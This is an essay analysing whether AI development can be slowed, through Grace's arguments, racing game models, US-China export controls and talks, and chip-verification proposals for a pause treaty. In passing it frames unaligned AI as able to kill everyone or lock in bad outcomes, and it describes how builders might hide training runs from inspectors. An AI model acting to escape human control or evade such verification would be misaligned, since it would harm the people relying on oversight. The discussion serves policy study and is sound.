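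Pfizer and Moderna could each have made billions of dollars from an earlier vaccine, but ethics boards controlled the decision. The boards had reason to resist the pressure because they get blamed when a trial goes badly and receive little credit when one goes well. Korzekwa thought a similar system might be worth considering for AI. It would need a reviewer who can refuse permission and does not share in the profits.

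Some readers saw these precedents as warnings. One LessWrong commenter argued that Grace's list was a strong case against slowing technology, because societies had banned promising research without investing in ways to do it safely. Korzekwa, who used nuclear power as evidence of how strong social norms can be, also thought public support for the current nuclear safety regime was "gravely mistaken". Grace can accept these criticisms, since her claim was about whether societies can restrain a technology. But people who cite the same examples to recommend restraint should also count the deaths that bad restraint has caused.

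### Nuclear weapons and the standard for success

Another commenter wrote that the world had held back productive uses of nuclear energy while doing comparatively little to prevent destructive ones. If AI followed that pattern, armies would develop dangerous systems and everyone else would lose the benefits.

A partial reply is that governments had atomic bombs before anyone ran a commercial nuclear plant, so rules for power companies could not restrict the most dangerous work. By contrast, private companies, which ordinary law can regulate, have built the most capable AI systems. A bomb also stays under its owner's control, whereas AGI of the kind Grace's readers feared would destroy its owner too. But that danger would deter only generals who believed in it, and a government could exempt its own projects from any law it passed.

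Grace thought nuclear non-proliferation was an impressive example of coordination. A commenter answered that five states had the bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty and about four had acquired it since, while the superpowers accumulated thousands of weapons. People consider the treaty a success because the world has so far survived this. If the first bomb used had been enough to destroy the world, even one armed state would have been too many.

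Korzekwa reached the same conclusion from the example of nuclear power. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two plants are about twice as bad as one, so blocking most plants removes most of the harm. But a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, so a world that restrained AI as successfully as it restrained nuclear power could still be destroyed.

This is a serious objection to relying on restraint forever, but a weaker objection to delay, because each builder who holds back may postpone the first dangerous system. Delay may also require only a few people to agree. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Grace asked what made coordination so difficult when four of the people apparently caught up in the race were themselves saying that AI posed a huge and imminent risk. An agreement among those four would gain some time, though how much would depend on who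 was close behind them.

### The step nobody can identify

The commenter who rejected Grace's comparison with eating sand gave the example of an AI 1% better than the current best. The extra 1% usually just means prettier artwork or better predictions of protein structure. Nobody knows which improvement would be fatal, and the commenter added that most people will probably guess wrong.

Small risks add up over many steps. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, the chance of a disaster over a hundred steps is almost 10%, even though no single step looks reckless. The commenter also pointed out that if 99 companies think the next step is too dangerous and one disagrees, that one can still take it. If each of 100 companies has an independent 1% chance of mistaking a fatal step for a safe one, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will make that mistake.

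People manage hazards without knowing exactly where the danger begins. The scientists at Asilomar did not know which experiments, if any, would cause a catastrophe, so they set precautions according to their best estimates. Before a challenge trial, doctors give volunteers a small dose of the pathogen and increase it until mild symptoms appear. Governments could similarly cap something measurable, such as the computing power used to train a model, well below the level that worries them. They would lose some harmless improvements, but they would not have to identify which step would be fatal.

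Increasing a dose gradually works because mild symptoms normally come before severe ones. If AI systems give no comparable warning, a regulator can only guess how much safety margin to leave. A limit also has to bind the most optimistic company, since that company will not stop on its own judgement.

### Could anyone see the work?

A limit is only useful if builders can't evade it. One commenter observed that nuclear and gain-of-function research need large, expensive laboratories, while theoretical progress in AI does not. Another thought that better algorithms probably already allowed a single graphics card to train a model as good as GPT-3. Korzekwa thought AI projects would also be harder to detect, because it becomes clear fairly early that somebody is building a nuclear plant, but a data centre that is training an AI may look much like one that is updating a search engine.

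The largest projects have since become easier to spot. According to AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, AI data centres need more electricity than the existing grid can supply, and AI companies are turning to nuclear power for the rest. An inspector could hardly overlook a site that large, but would still need a way to check what its computers were doing. Improving algorithms would also let smaller sites do work that once needed a large one.

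Governments can also control the supply of chips, though this gives sellers a reason to look for loopholes. The United States had begun restricting exports of AI chips to China shortly before Grace published. A commenter noted that Nvidia had reportedly developed the A800, a version of its A100 chip that followed the letter of the rules but probably not the spirit.

### Who gets the money

Korzekwa thought the biggest reason to doubt the three cases was uncertainty about who could have captured the value. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but Heninger estimated the net gain to a large country at only around $10 billion a year, and a coastal city could protect itself with dykes for a similar price or less. Much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power goes to people who breathe cleaner air and pay nothing for it. Governments and companies therefore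 had much less incentive to pursue these technologies than their total value would imply.

AI companies can charge their users directly. Korzekwa expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and mentioned that Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Armies also want the technology. The historical cases show that societies can restrain something valuable for decades, sometimes losing much money and many lives as a result, but none shows that restraint would last when a few companies could profit greatly by ending it and governments saw a military advantage in letting them.

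Even nuclear power is now a weaker example of a valuable technology that the world holds back. For more than four decades, hardly anyone began building a reactor in the United States, but AI companies have given the government a new reason to relax the rules. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, says the government is fast-tracking new nuclear plants to meet demand from data centres, in ways the institute considers dangerous.

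## Would rivals race ahead?

One argument against a slowdown was that anyone who held back would give the lead to companies or governments that didn't. Grace put this first in her summary of Scott Alexander's reasons for leaving AI companies alone, asking whether people wanted to lose an arms race. She replied that it was far from obvious that AI was an arms race.

### The case for racing

On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagined a campaign to shame AI companies the way environmentalists shame oil companies. He thought it would mostly hurt companies whose leaders and employees could be shamed, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those leaders had second thoughts or employees quit, the lead would pass to companies like Facebook and Salesforce, which cared less about safety. Regulation could restrain those companies too, but American regulation doesn't affect China.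 He asked readers whether they would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048.

Alexander made up these dates, and he noted that the real choice might be between 2030 and 2060, which would allow thirty more years of alignment research. People often leave this out when they repeat the objection. Even in his main example, the world gets eight more years along with a more careless builder. Whether that outcome is worse depends on whether eight years of research would remove more danger than the careless builder would add.

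Grace's friends had a different argument for racing, based on values. When she said that nobody has a reason to race if both sides would die, they answered that there might be a small chance of surviving, and that the other side would build AI anyway. She suggested working on safety instead, since that would help whoever won. They doubted that a rival would use the research. She thought any group of humans with access to vast intelligence had a similar chance of creating a good world. They replied that a foolish winner might "lock in" its first ideas, meaning use AI to make badly thought-out values permanent. They argued that with the whole future at stake, a small difference between winners could matter more than a large chance of death.

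Simple arithmetic gives this argument some support. Suppose a rival's victory would be worth half as much as one's own, holding back guarantees the rival's victory, and racing gives each side an even chance of winning. Racing then raises the average value of a future in which people survive from 0.5 to 0.75, so it is worthwhile unless it cuts the chance of survival by more than a third, whether that chance starts at 90% or at 3%. Grace's friends were therefore right that a small chance of survival doesn't settle whether to race, but they also needed to show that racing wouldn't make that chance much smaller.

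Others feared a Chinese victory more than they feared AI. One LessWrong commenter described this view, which people such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had expressed in public. They thought a Chinese dictatorship could last forever if only democracies gave up AI, and that this was more likely than AI turning against humanity. They also pointed out that AI safety had attracted less interest in China than in democracies, so they believed an American lead would reduce the risk of accidents too.

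A treaty might not remove the fear that rivals would race ahead. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a writer who considers arms control very unstable near superintelligence because "breakout" is too easy, and whoever defects first might gain a decisive advantage before anyone can respond. A reader of Astral Codex Ten worried about slower cheating, in which China could build chip factories during a mutual pause. Even if the United States caught it breaking the agreement, a ten-year lead might have shrunk to two years or to nothing.

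### Three simple games

Grace examined the logic of racing with three invented games. In each, two players choose at the same time whether to build, and building lowers a player's payoff by 1 unit.

In the first game, the arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other player owns, which is worth 10. In the second, the "suicide race", everyone loses 10 if anybody builds. In the third, the "safety-or-suicide race", there is a 50% chance that everyone loses 10 if anybody builds. If that doesn't happen, the rules of the arms race apply. The table shows one player's average payoff in each game. The last column uses a general probability of disaster, p, instead of 50%.

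| Who builds | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race | Any p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you | 9 | −11 | −1 | 9 − 20p |
| Only your rival | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −1 | −11 | −6 | −1 − 10p |

In the arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the rival does, although both would prefer that neither built. In the suicide race, a player who understands the rules never builds. Someone who thinks misaligned AI means near-certain death is in this game, and has no reason to build just because others are building. In the third game, the best choice is to copy the rival.

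A lone builder spends 1, gains 10 with probability 1 − p and loses 10 with probability p, for an expected value of 9 − 20p. This is better than the 0 from mutual restraint when p is below 0.45. If the rival is building, a player who abstains loses 10 whether the rival wins or disaster strikes. A player who also builds has an expected value of −1 − 10p, which is better than −10 when p is below 0.9.

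| Probability of disaster | Best choice if the rival abstains | Best choice if the rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Abstain | Build |
| Above 90% | Abstain | Abstain |

Grace said she made up the payoffs behind these thresholds, so they don't show how dangerous AI would really have to be before a country should stop. She pointed out that human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of researching AI. If the disaster counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. The upper threshold stays at 90%, because once a rival is building, a player who abstains faces the same disaster. Players who assign a larger loss to extinction are therefore much less willing to build alone, but just as willing to build when a rival does.

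The middle range therefore becomes very wide, and within it each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With a 50% chance of disaster and Grace's original payoffs, a player should build if the rival is more than 20% likely to build. Counting disaster as a loss of 100 raises that threshold to 92%. A government that cares enough about extinction can hold off despite a lot of doubt about its rival, unless it is nearly certain that the rival is building.

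Carl Shulman argued that policymakers and researchers expected far more good from AI, and governments feared each other more, than Grace's payoffs implied. In her games, the only reward for building is what the winner takes from the loser. If a successful builder also created 10 units of new wealth for itself, the lower threshold would rise from 45% to 63%. People who expect great benefits can therefore reason the same way as Grace and still consider a high risk worth taking.

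### Helping a rival to be safe

The games offer only two choices, so Grace also made a spreadsheet in which two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. A player who puts more into capabilities is more likely to reach AGI first. Each player's total safety is their own safety work plus a fraction of the other's. The outcome depends on who wins and whether the winner's AGI is aligned. In a second version, players choose how fast to go, and the amount of alignment work is fixed in advance.

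In the spreadsheet, working only on safety is your best choice even in an example from Grace that sounds like an obvious case for racing. In her example, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of killing everyone, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety. If you do the same, you have an even chance of winning, but if you work only on safety, you are certain to lose. A careful winner always chooses the better of two mediocre futures and makes good use of aligned AGI, while the rival has a 5% chance of getting each of these wrong. Half of your safety work helps the rival.

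Anyone can check this by hand under these assumptions. Utopia is worth 100 and extinction 0. The mediocre futures are worth 5 or −5, as in Grace's example. Full safety guarantees alignment, and half safety gives a 50% chance of it. Unaligned AGI that causes neither disaster nor lock-in turns out as well as aligned AGI would have in the same hands.

| Situation | Average value |
| --- | --- |
| You win with no safety work | 86.4 |
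| The rival wins with no safety work | 81.8 |
| The rival wins with half safety | 88.3 |
| You race: an even chance of the first two outcomes | 84.1 |
| You work only on safety: the third outcome | 88.3 |

Giving up all chance of winning raises the expected value by about 4 points. Even a certain win without safety work would be worth less than a rival's win with half safety. If the chance of winning falls linearly as safety work increases, every mixture of racing and safety work is also worse than safety work alone.

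The result depends on how much of the safety work reaches the rival and how likely the rival is to ruin an aligned AGI. Racing is better than doing only safety work if less than about 18% of that work helps the rival, or if the rival's chance of ruining an aligned AGI is above 13% (the example assumes 5%). If the ruin would be a permanent tyranny, as bad as utopia is good, the 13% threshold falls to about 7%. Someone who thinks the Chinese government would probably build a tyranny can therefore accept Grace's model and still want to race. Grace claimed only that the right speed was not obvious and that the results did not match people's intuitions.

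Sharing safety work can also tempt builders to do less of it. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, by researchers at UCLA, reports that a race becomes more dangerous when the eventual loser's effort has a larger effect on safety. This happens because of moral hazard, in which people take more risks when somebody else bears part of the burden of preventing harm. Grace's example avoids this problem because the rival already does no safety work. Two builders who each hoped to rely on the other's safety research might both neglect their own.

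### Racing without a reason to race

Grace made the argument to a wider audience in a 2023 essay for Time. In an ordinary arms race, one side can get ahead and win. With AI, she wrote, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so a side can lose by rushing. She compared this to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that although sprinting might break the ice, he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway.

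The sprinter could be right about Bob, but he may be wrong to ignore how much his own running adds to the danger. Grace listed that added danger among the facts that determine whether racing makes sense, along with how much a slower pace improves safety, how others respond, and whether coming second means a small loss or a catastrophe. She also thought that "we" might not share the interests of the people racing. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may hardly matter to most people, but it matters a lot to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune.

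By 2026 many companies were moving as fast as they could, and people told Grace that this proved her wrong. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, answered that they were confusing behaviour with incentives. She argued that an event where all the prizes are for checkers isn't really a chess tournament, even if chess champions play aggressive chess there and believe it is one. She also compared the race to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies could, without knowing whether the horses contained treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters because some arguments work only if racing is in the racers' interest, such as a company's claim that the race justifies risking other people's lives, or the claim that talks are pointless because rivals have too much to gain from speed.

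Even so, Grace acknowledged in 2022 that in the middle range of her game, it makes sense to build if the other side is building, whether or not the other side is acting sensibly. Holding back in the hope of mutual restraint didn't necessarily make sense if the opponent was racing by mistake, though she thought it looked better when combined with talking to the opponent. So the Trojan horse comparison is more useful as a reason to correct people's beliefs than as a reason to ignore what they are doing.

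### Restraint without a treaty

Grace argued that many kinds of coordinated behaviour don't depend on a central agreement that everyone has a constant incentive to break, though she thought people pictured coordination that way. Her examples included not eating sand out of self-interest, following fashion, and observing norms about what one may say in public. A small group can sustain a norm by shaming both people who break it and people who fail to defend it. Governments might likewise adopt similar laws without negotiating. She argued that every rational government should worry about losing power to automated systems whose goals nobody can check.

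She added that if American leaders would accept limits but feared that China would race ahead, then China was in an excellent position to propose a mutual slowdown, and somebody could explain this to people there. She had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia for her survey, and perhaps a hundred replied. She found dealing with them a lot like dealing with researchers in the United States. This shows that Chinese and other Asian researchers can be reached by email, but not that they can influence their governments.

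A Carnegie Endowment analysis from July 2026 similarly argues that each of the two governments can develop AI and reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and that the most important decisions will be domestic. Talks can still make systems in both countries safer and let each side learn what precautions the other takes. Restraint out of self-interest works best against accidents that would hurt the country responsible, and less well when a precaution would make a country lose its lead and mostly benefit everyone else.

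Alexander was pessimistic about an agreement with China, which he described as "not technically prevented by the laws of physics". When he told people in AI policy how difficult it would be, they asked whether it was harder than technical alignment, and he conceded the point. Grace later made the same comparison central to her essay.

### Builders who disagree about the danger

Grace's games assume that both players know the probability of disaster and agree on it, which real builders don't. Suppose one company puts the probability at 30% and another at 60%. With Grace's payoffs, the first company will build regardless of what the second does. The second would prefer that nobody built, but its best choice is to build too because the first will, so one company's optimism is enough to start a race.

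A LessWrong commenter suggested that AI begins as an arms race and turns into a suicide race at some unknown level of capability. Each builder can only vaguely estimate that level, and has a strong incentive to go right up to the point they think is dangerous. With enough builders, somebody's estimate will be too high. The commenter thought the remedy was to share estimates and reach a common view, but that such conversations with the largest companies were lacking.

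Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) models this problem as a contest in which players compete through an unsafe activity that kills them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Everyone ends up at the same level of activity, even if some players value the prize more than others. The most reckless player alone determines which levels are stable. Extra competitors make everyone somewhat less reckless, and most of the danger comes from having two competitors instead of one. In this model, persuading most of the industry would achieve little unless the most reckless company also changed its mind.

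At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why pausing together is so difficult.

In their model, two firms improve their technology at a steady speed until they choose to stop for good. A firm that stops keeps earning money from what it has built, though less if its rival continues. The risk of disaster rises, or at least doesn't fall, as the most advanced technology improves, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. If each firm can instantly see whether the other has stopped, the race always ends, provided the risk eventually becomes large enough to outweigh the profits. Each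 firm knows that the other will see it stop and will then have good reason to stop too.

Competing firms can still accept a high risk of disaster. Each firm weighs how fast further development would increase its profits against how likely a disaster is in the meantime. If development would raise profits by 30% a year, the firm accepts a risk of destruction of up to about 30% a year. This calculation includes the firm's own losses but not everyone else's. A monopolist makes a similar calculation, so removing the competition would not by itself produce a pace the public would consider safe.

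Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. Each firm wants the other to stop first. If the delay is long enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If it is short enough, both firms stop in every possible outcome of the model, but on average they go too far by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect a rival of being a fanatic who will never stop. Even two rational firms race to disaster if this suspicion is strong, but they are guaranteed to coordinate at least partially if it is weak. In between, they could stop immediately or race endlessly. Somewhat faster monitoring can then make things worse, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. To help, monitoring has to be fast enough that a firm can safely stop first.

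This is the strongest theoretical support for a point Grace made mostly by intuition, that talking and observing can get players out of a race. It also adds a point she left out, that promises matter less than quick evidence that the other side has kept them. The model simplifies in places, especially by assuming that stopping is permanent. A company that pauses training can quickly restart, which makes pausing safer for the company but less reassuring to its rivals.

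Another commenter found it very odd to discuss arms races through payoff tables without considering the wartime atomic bomb. Scientists on the American project had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated that it would not, and carried on, largely because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, and Allied investigators learned late in 1944 that it had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat left the project for reasons of conscience, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb on Japan.

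The example partly supports Grace, since the Americans were racing an opponent that had largely dropped out. But it also shows that learning this can matter little once a project has money, momentum and other uses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop when they see that their rival has stopped and the risk outweighs the profit. The Americans thought the risk was tiny and still had a war to win. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* is more pessimistic, concluding that whatever can be built will be built, but it adds that early decisions can still affect how people use it.

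### How far behind is China?

How much a slowdown would hurt the United States depends on the size of its lead. In October 2022, the United States began restricting exports to China of AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed the A800 to comply with the rules. It could exchange data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit, compared with 600 for the A100. The government extended the controls to cover the A800 in October 2023. By then Chinese companies had bought many such chips, and DeepSeek used about 2,000 of a similar model, the H800, to train the system behind its breakthrough in January 2025.

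The US government has applied the policy inconsistently. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of another reduced-performance chip, the H20, and then allowed them again in exchange for a share of the revenue. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Smugglers have also brought restricted chips into China.

China still has a serious shortage of computing power. It has plenty of electricity, but its leading AI chipmaker, Huawei, makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so a short American delay would probably not put China ahead immediately.

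By December 2025, Alexander was much less worried, at least about modest safety measures. In an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), he argued that their effect on the race with China was too small for anyone to be sure whether it helped or hurt. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he put the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one and the cost of safety rules at no more than 1–2% of training costs. Chip exports mattered far more, and different policies could leave the United States with anywhere from 1.7 to 30 times as much computing power as China.

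These figures are a good answer to people who oppose safety tests because of China, but they give less support to a long halt. If American computing power stopped growing while China's tripled every year, a tenfold lead would last about two years. Alexander's first argument, about the careful losing ground to the careless, therefore gets stronger as the proposed slowdown gets longer.

Export controls can slow dangerous AI in China and make an American pause less risky, but they can also convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants to win rather than cooperate. A commenter on the EA Forum who works on export controls defended them as leverage, arguing that China has more reason to accept a mutual pause if the alternative is a race it is losing, and that the United States would be foolish to give up its advantage before negotiations. The leverage works only if the United States would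 trade that advantage for a pause. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* describes a harsher choice, in which the United States can safely be cautious only if it gets an enforceable treaty or disrupts China's ability to build AI.

### Talks with China

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These were small steps, and the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in June 2026 that he saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. It seemed to him that only money and physical limits really constrained the companies or the two superpowers.

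Trump and Xi went further when they met that September. They agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents that involve AI (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In China's account of the talks, Xi proposed that the two countries work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

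An incident channel might stop an accident from becoming a war, but it doesn't require anyone to develop AI more slowly. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that by 19 November Trump and Xi were again far apart in public, with Trump rejecting global regulation and Xi calling for cooperation on safety. Grace was right that it is possible to talk to China about the danger, but the talks have not yet tested whether either country would slow down.

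An agreed slowdown need not stop AI progress. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo discussed a deal between the United States and China under which AI would still transform the economy so quickly that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments might find it easier to accept a limit that left them most of the economic benefits, but they would still want to know that the other side was keeping to it.

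### Checking that a rival has stopped

MIRI governance researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people keep using today's safer systems. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries don't trust each other. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them.

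Chips are convenient to count because large training runs need so many. An Nvidia H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size that Biden's 2023 order required companies to report, takes about 8,000 chip-years. A company with 100,000 chips could finish it in a month. A secret project with 10,000 would need more than nine months, and one with 1,000 eight years. An inspector who knew where nearly all the chips were would have a decent chance of catching a violation before the run finished.

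Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are computing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the owner would have to show that each snapshot came from a training run that obeyed the rules. The owner could keep the model's details secret from foreign governments, but would have to accept regular inspections and special equipment or software. Countries would also have to monitor chip factories to keep governments from stockpiling unregistered chips.

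Such a system could guard against slow cheating better than against breakout. If China built new factories during a pause, inspectors could notice long before the factories produced enough chips to matter. But a hidden cluster that is harmless when the agreement begins may become dangerous as algorithms improve. Research on algorithms also leaves far less physical evidence than a data centre, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs, though the research restrictions would be the hardest part of an agreement for inspectors to check.

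## Would a slowdown campaign turn AI companies against safety?

In 2022 safety researchers mostly got access to the models and computers they needed to check by working for AI companies or staying on good terms with them, and many feared that a campaign to slow AI would end those good relations. In Grace's summary of Scott Alexander's objections, such a campaign would mean "defecting" against friends whose goodwill helped to get safety taken seriously.

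### One community

Alexander opened *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* with a section headed *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, which asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to the same social world. Exxon and Shell would work on "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace would work on "fossil fuel safety", and they would all go to the same parties. Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He thought AI safety already worked like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies advancing AI.

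Alexander could see how this might make sense to the people involved, since the same industry builds aeroplanes and keeps them from crashing. But many people in AI safety thought the best hope was to delay superintelligence until somebody knew how to align it, and advancing AI seemed to do the opposite.

AI companies and people worried about AI safety had been close since the companies were founded. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, wrote his 2007 doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Hassabis had said that as superintelligence got closer, it might be best to pause and ask the world's greatest minds to study the systems in detail. Alexander guessed that DeepMind had hoped to gather the talent in one careful company, so that nobody would need to race. OpenAI's founders also talked about the danger, but they probably started a race by creating a competitor. Some of OpenAI's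 safety researchers then left to found Anthropic, which raised $580 million, mostly from effective altruists and people in LessWrong's circle who believed its promises about safety. Alexander wrote that people worried about alignment, besides failing to fight AI companies, kept creating them and leading investment in them.

A LessWrong reply, also titled *the broader fossil fuel community*, questioned the comparison. Most environmentalists do not accept that fossil fuels will be an important part of the future, whereas AI safety researchers may believe in the importance of AI even more than the people building it. The reply likened these researchers to environmentalists who want clean fossil fuels. It called for more people in the role of alternative energy advocates, who would care about long-term progress but refuse to accept that AGI is inevitable. If both groups expect AGI to decide the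 future, they will both want to be where people are building it, a motive that friendship alone doesn't explain.

### What the safety community could lose

The most common question Alexander got about AI safety was why the movement did not oppose the companies more. He ruled out anything violent or illegal, which would be the quickest way to lose all support. He had in mind milder hostility, such as glaring a little at a friend who took a job in capabilities research, or pressing for regulation. People might press for regulation because they trusted governments to regulate wisely, or because they expected burdensome rules to hobble the industry, as rules on genetically modified crops had in Europe.

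Alexander called the argument for betraying the AI companies "pretty slim". Besides his argument about races, he had three reasons for keeping the alliance. The companies funded their safety teams well and gave them the latest models to study, and he thought the teams did good work. Safety research also needed recruits, and most AI researchers outside the field were students, academics or open-source contributors who had nothing against it. If safety advocates tried as hard as possible to prevent AI research, those people might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Finally, companies might cooperate on temporary measures. Alexander knew of a team that was asking them to adopt a common policy on publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening.

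Alexander also looked for a slowdown that companies might welcome. Regulators could allow only three big technology companies to research AGI, and require them to do it very slowly and carefully. This would give safety advocates their delay while ridding the three companies of smaller competitors. As a "sort-of-libertarian", he hated the idea but would accept it if nothing else worked.

These benefits matter most to people who expect alignment research to succeed. The readers lc had addressed in April thought nobody would learn to control future models in time, so access to the newest one would do little to reassure them. Alexander was also not confident that the alliance would achieve anything. When he asked people working on AI policy what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be a secret.

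### The fear of making enemies

Grace quoted Steven Byrnes, who expected any attempt to slow AGI research through regulation to fail, because everyone likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought the attempt would also make AI researchers see safety people "as their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". She also cited Yudkowsky on the worry that spreading fear about AI would alienate the top companies.

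Rohin Shah was more concerned with the effect of rules than with anyone's feelings. He objected that strategies for slowing AI would probably "disproportionately penalize safety-conscious actors", and gave the example of computing limits that miss the companies that dismiss the risk. A commenter on the EA Forum answered a similar objection by saying that it didn't matter much which company built AGI first, because the most responsible company might avoid destroying the world itself and still be unable to use AGI safely. This is a good answer only for someone who thinks that even the careful companies are far from solving alignment.

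A commenter under lc's post had once argued against calling for bans. The commenter reasoned that governments find it very hard to limit fossil fuel emissions even though climate scientists almost all agree about the danger, and that it would be much harder if climatology did not exist and the only recognised experts were petroleum engineers and oil executives. The commenter saw AGI as being in roughly that situation, and so had wanted to convince people in the industry first and avoid antagonising them with demands for bans, "at least not yet".

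The commenter changed their mind for two reasons. Their median forecast for AGI had moved from about 2040 to about 2030, which left less time to win people over. They also no longer relied on the assumption behind the case for patience, that a ban would get easier as AGI approached and people saw alarming demonstrations.

Another commenter worried about losing influence with governments. In a crisis, officials turn to experts they already know and may accept very drastic advice from them, as they did with Covid-19 lockdowns. The commenter could imagine officials trusting experts less if those experts had caused trouble with grassroots campaigns, but was not sure.

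Friendship with the companies can also damage public trust. An EA Forum reader described how developers look to outsiders when they voice concern about safety and then release a product without having solved the problem. The reader was tempted to conclude that the developers were either insincere or "willingly courting doom". Safety advocates who defend such a company risk giving the same impression.

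### Betrayal and punishment

Grace thought it was unreasonable to describe a push for caution as betrayal. She argued that AI researchers probably don't want to destroy the world and that many agree the risk is serious, so campaigning for caution would mean cooperating with "many if not most" of them. About half of the researchers in her survey were more pessimistic than she was. She also denied that anyone had a moral right to endanger the world, and asked why cooperation should mean safety advocates giving way while the more reckless researchers go ahead and build dangerous AI. She thought that if anything counted as defection, it was probably building machines that might plausibly destroy the world, or standing by while others did.

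She accepted that the people in control of AI might respond badly, but she wanted her readers to call this "we might get punished", not "we shouldn't defect". The distinction matters morally, because someone who believes they are betraying a friend may stop before estimating how bad the punishment would be. But it doesn't make the punishment any less severe. Alexander's fears about lost funding, model access and recruits are all fears of punishment, and a company can cut off a critic who has done nothing wrong.

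Her point about shared fear also bears on the practical worry, because sympathetic researchers might defend a campaign inside their companies. However, her survey covered authors at academic conferences, who may differ from the staff of leading AI companies. Carl Shulman thought that even at the few companies with substantial safety work, the "power-weighted average of staff" was extremely keen to race to the front, at least until catastrophe was near or governments were convinced enough to coordinate a slowdown. Sympathetic researchers with no say over budgets can't do much for a safety team that has lost the leadership's support.

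Her better practical answer was that someone else could run the campaign. Pressing for a slowdown could betray the AI safety community's friendship with AI companies only if that community did it, and many people outside it also have a stake in whether AI kills them. This depends on companies distinguishing between their critics, which they may not bother to do. Outside campaigners may also have less technical knowledge.

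Grace added that talk of betrayal could do harm by itself. If someone calls every evening out with friends "cheating on my partner", the partner may reasonably feel hurt, even though the evenings are innocent. Similarly, AI researchers who keep hearing that safety advocates consider a slowdown treacherous may take a request for one as an attack.

### How the companies responded in 2023

The open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause, was the first large test. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but he agreed that safety needed more rigour. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. In May he, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, and Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. In July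 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. No leading company agreed to the pause, but the letter had not made them abandon safety either.

Some people still thought the criticism had gone too far. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* argues that OpenAI was easy to attack because its products and public statements were so visible, and that joining in the criticism would teach present and future companies to be less forthright about the danger. This could do real harm, but outsiders would struggle to measure it because they rarely learn what a company has decided not to tell them.

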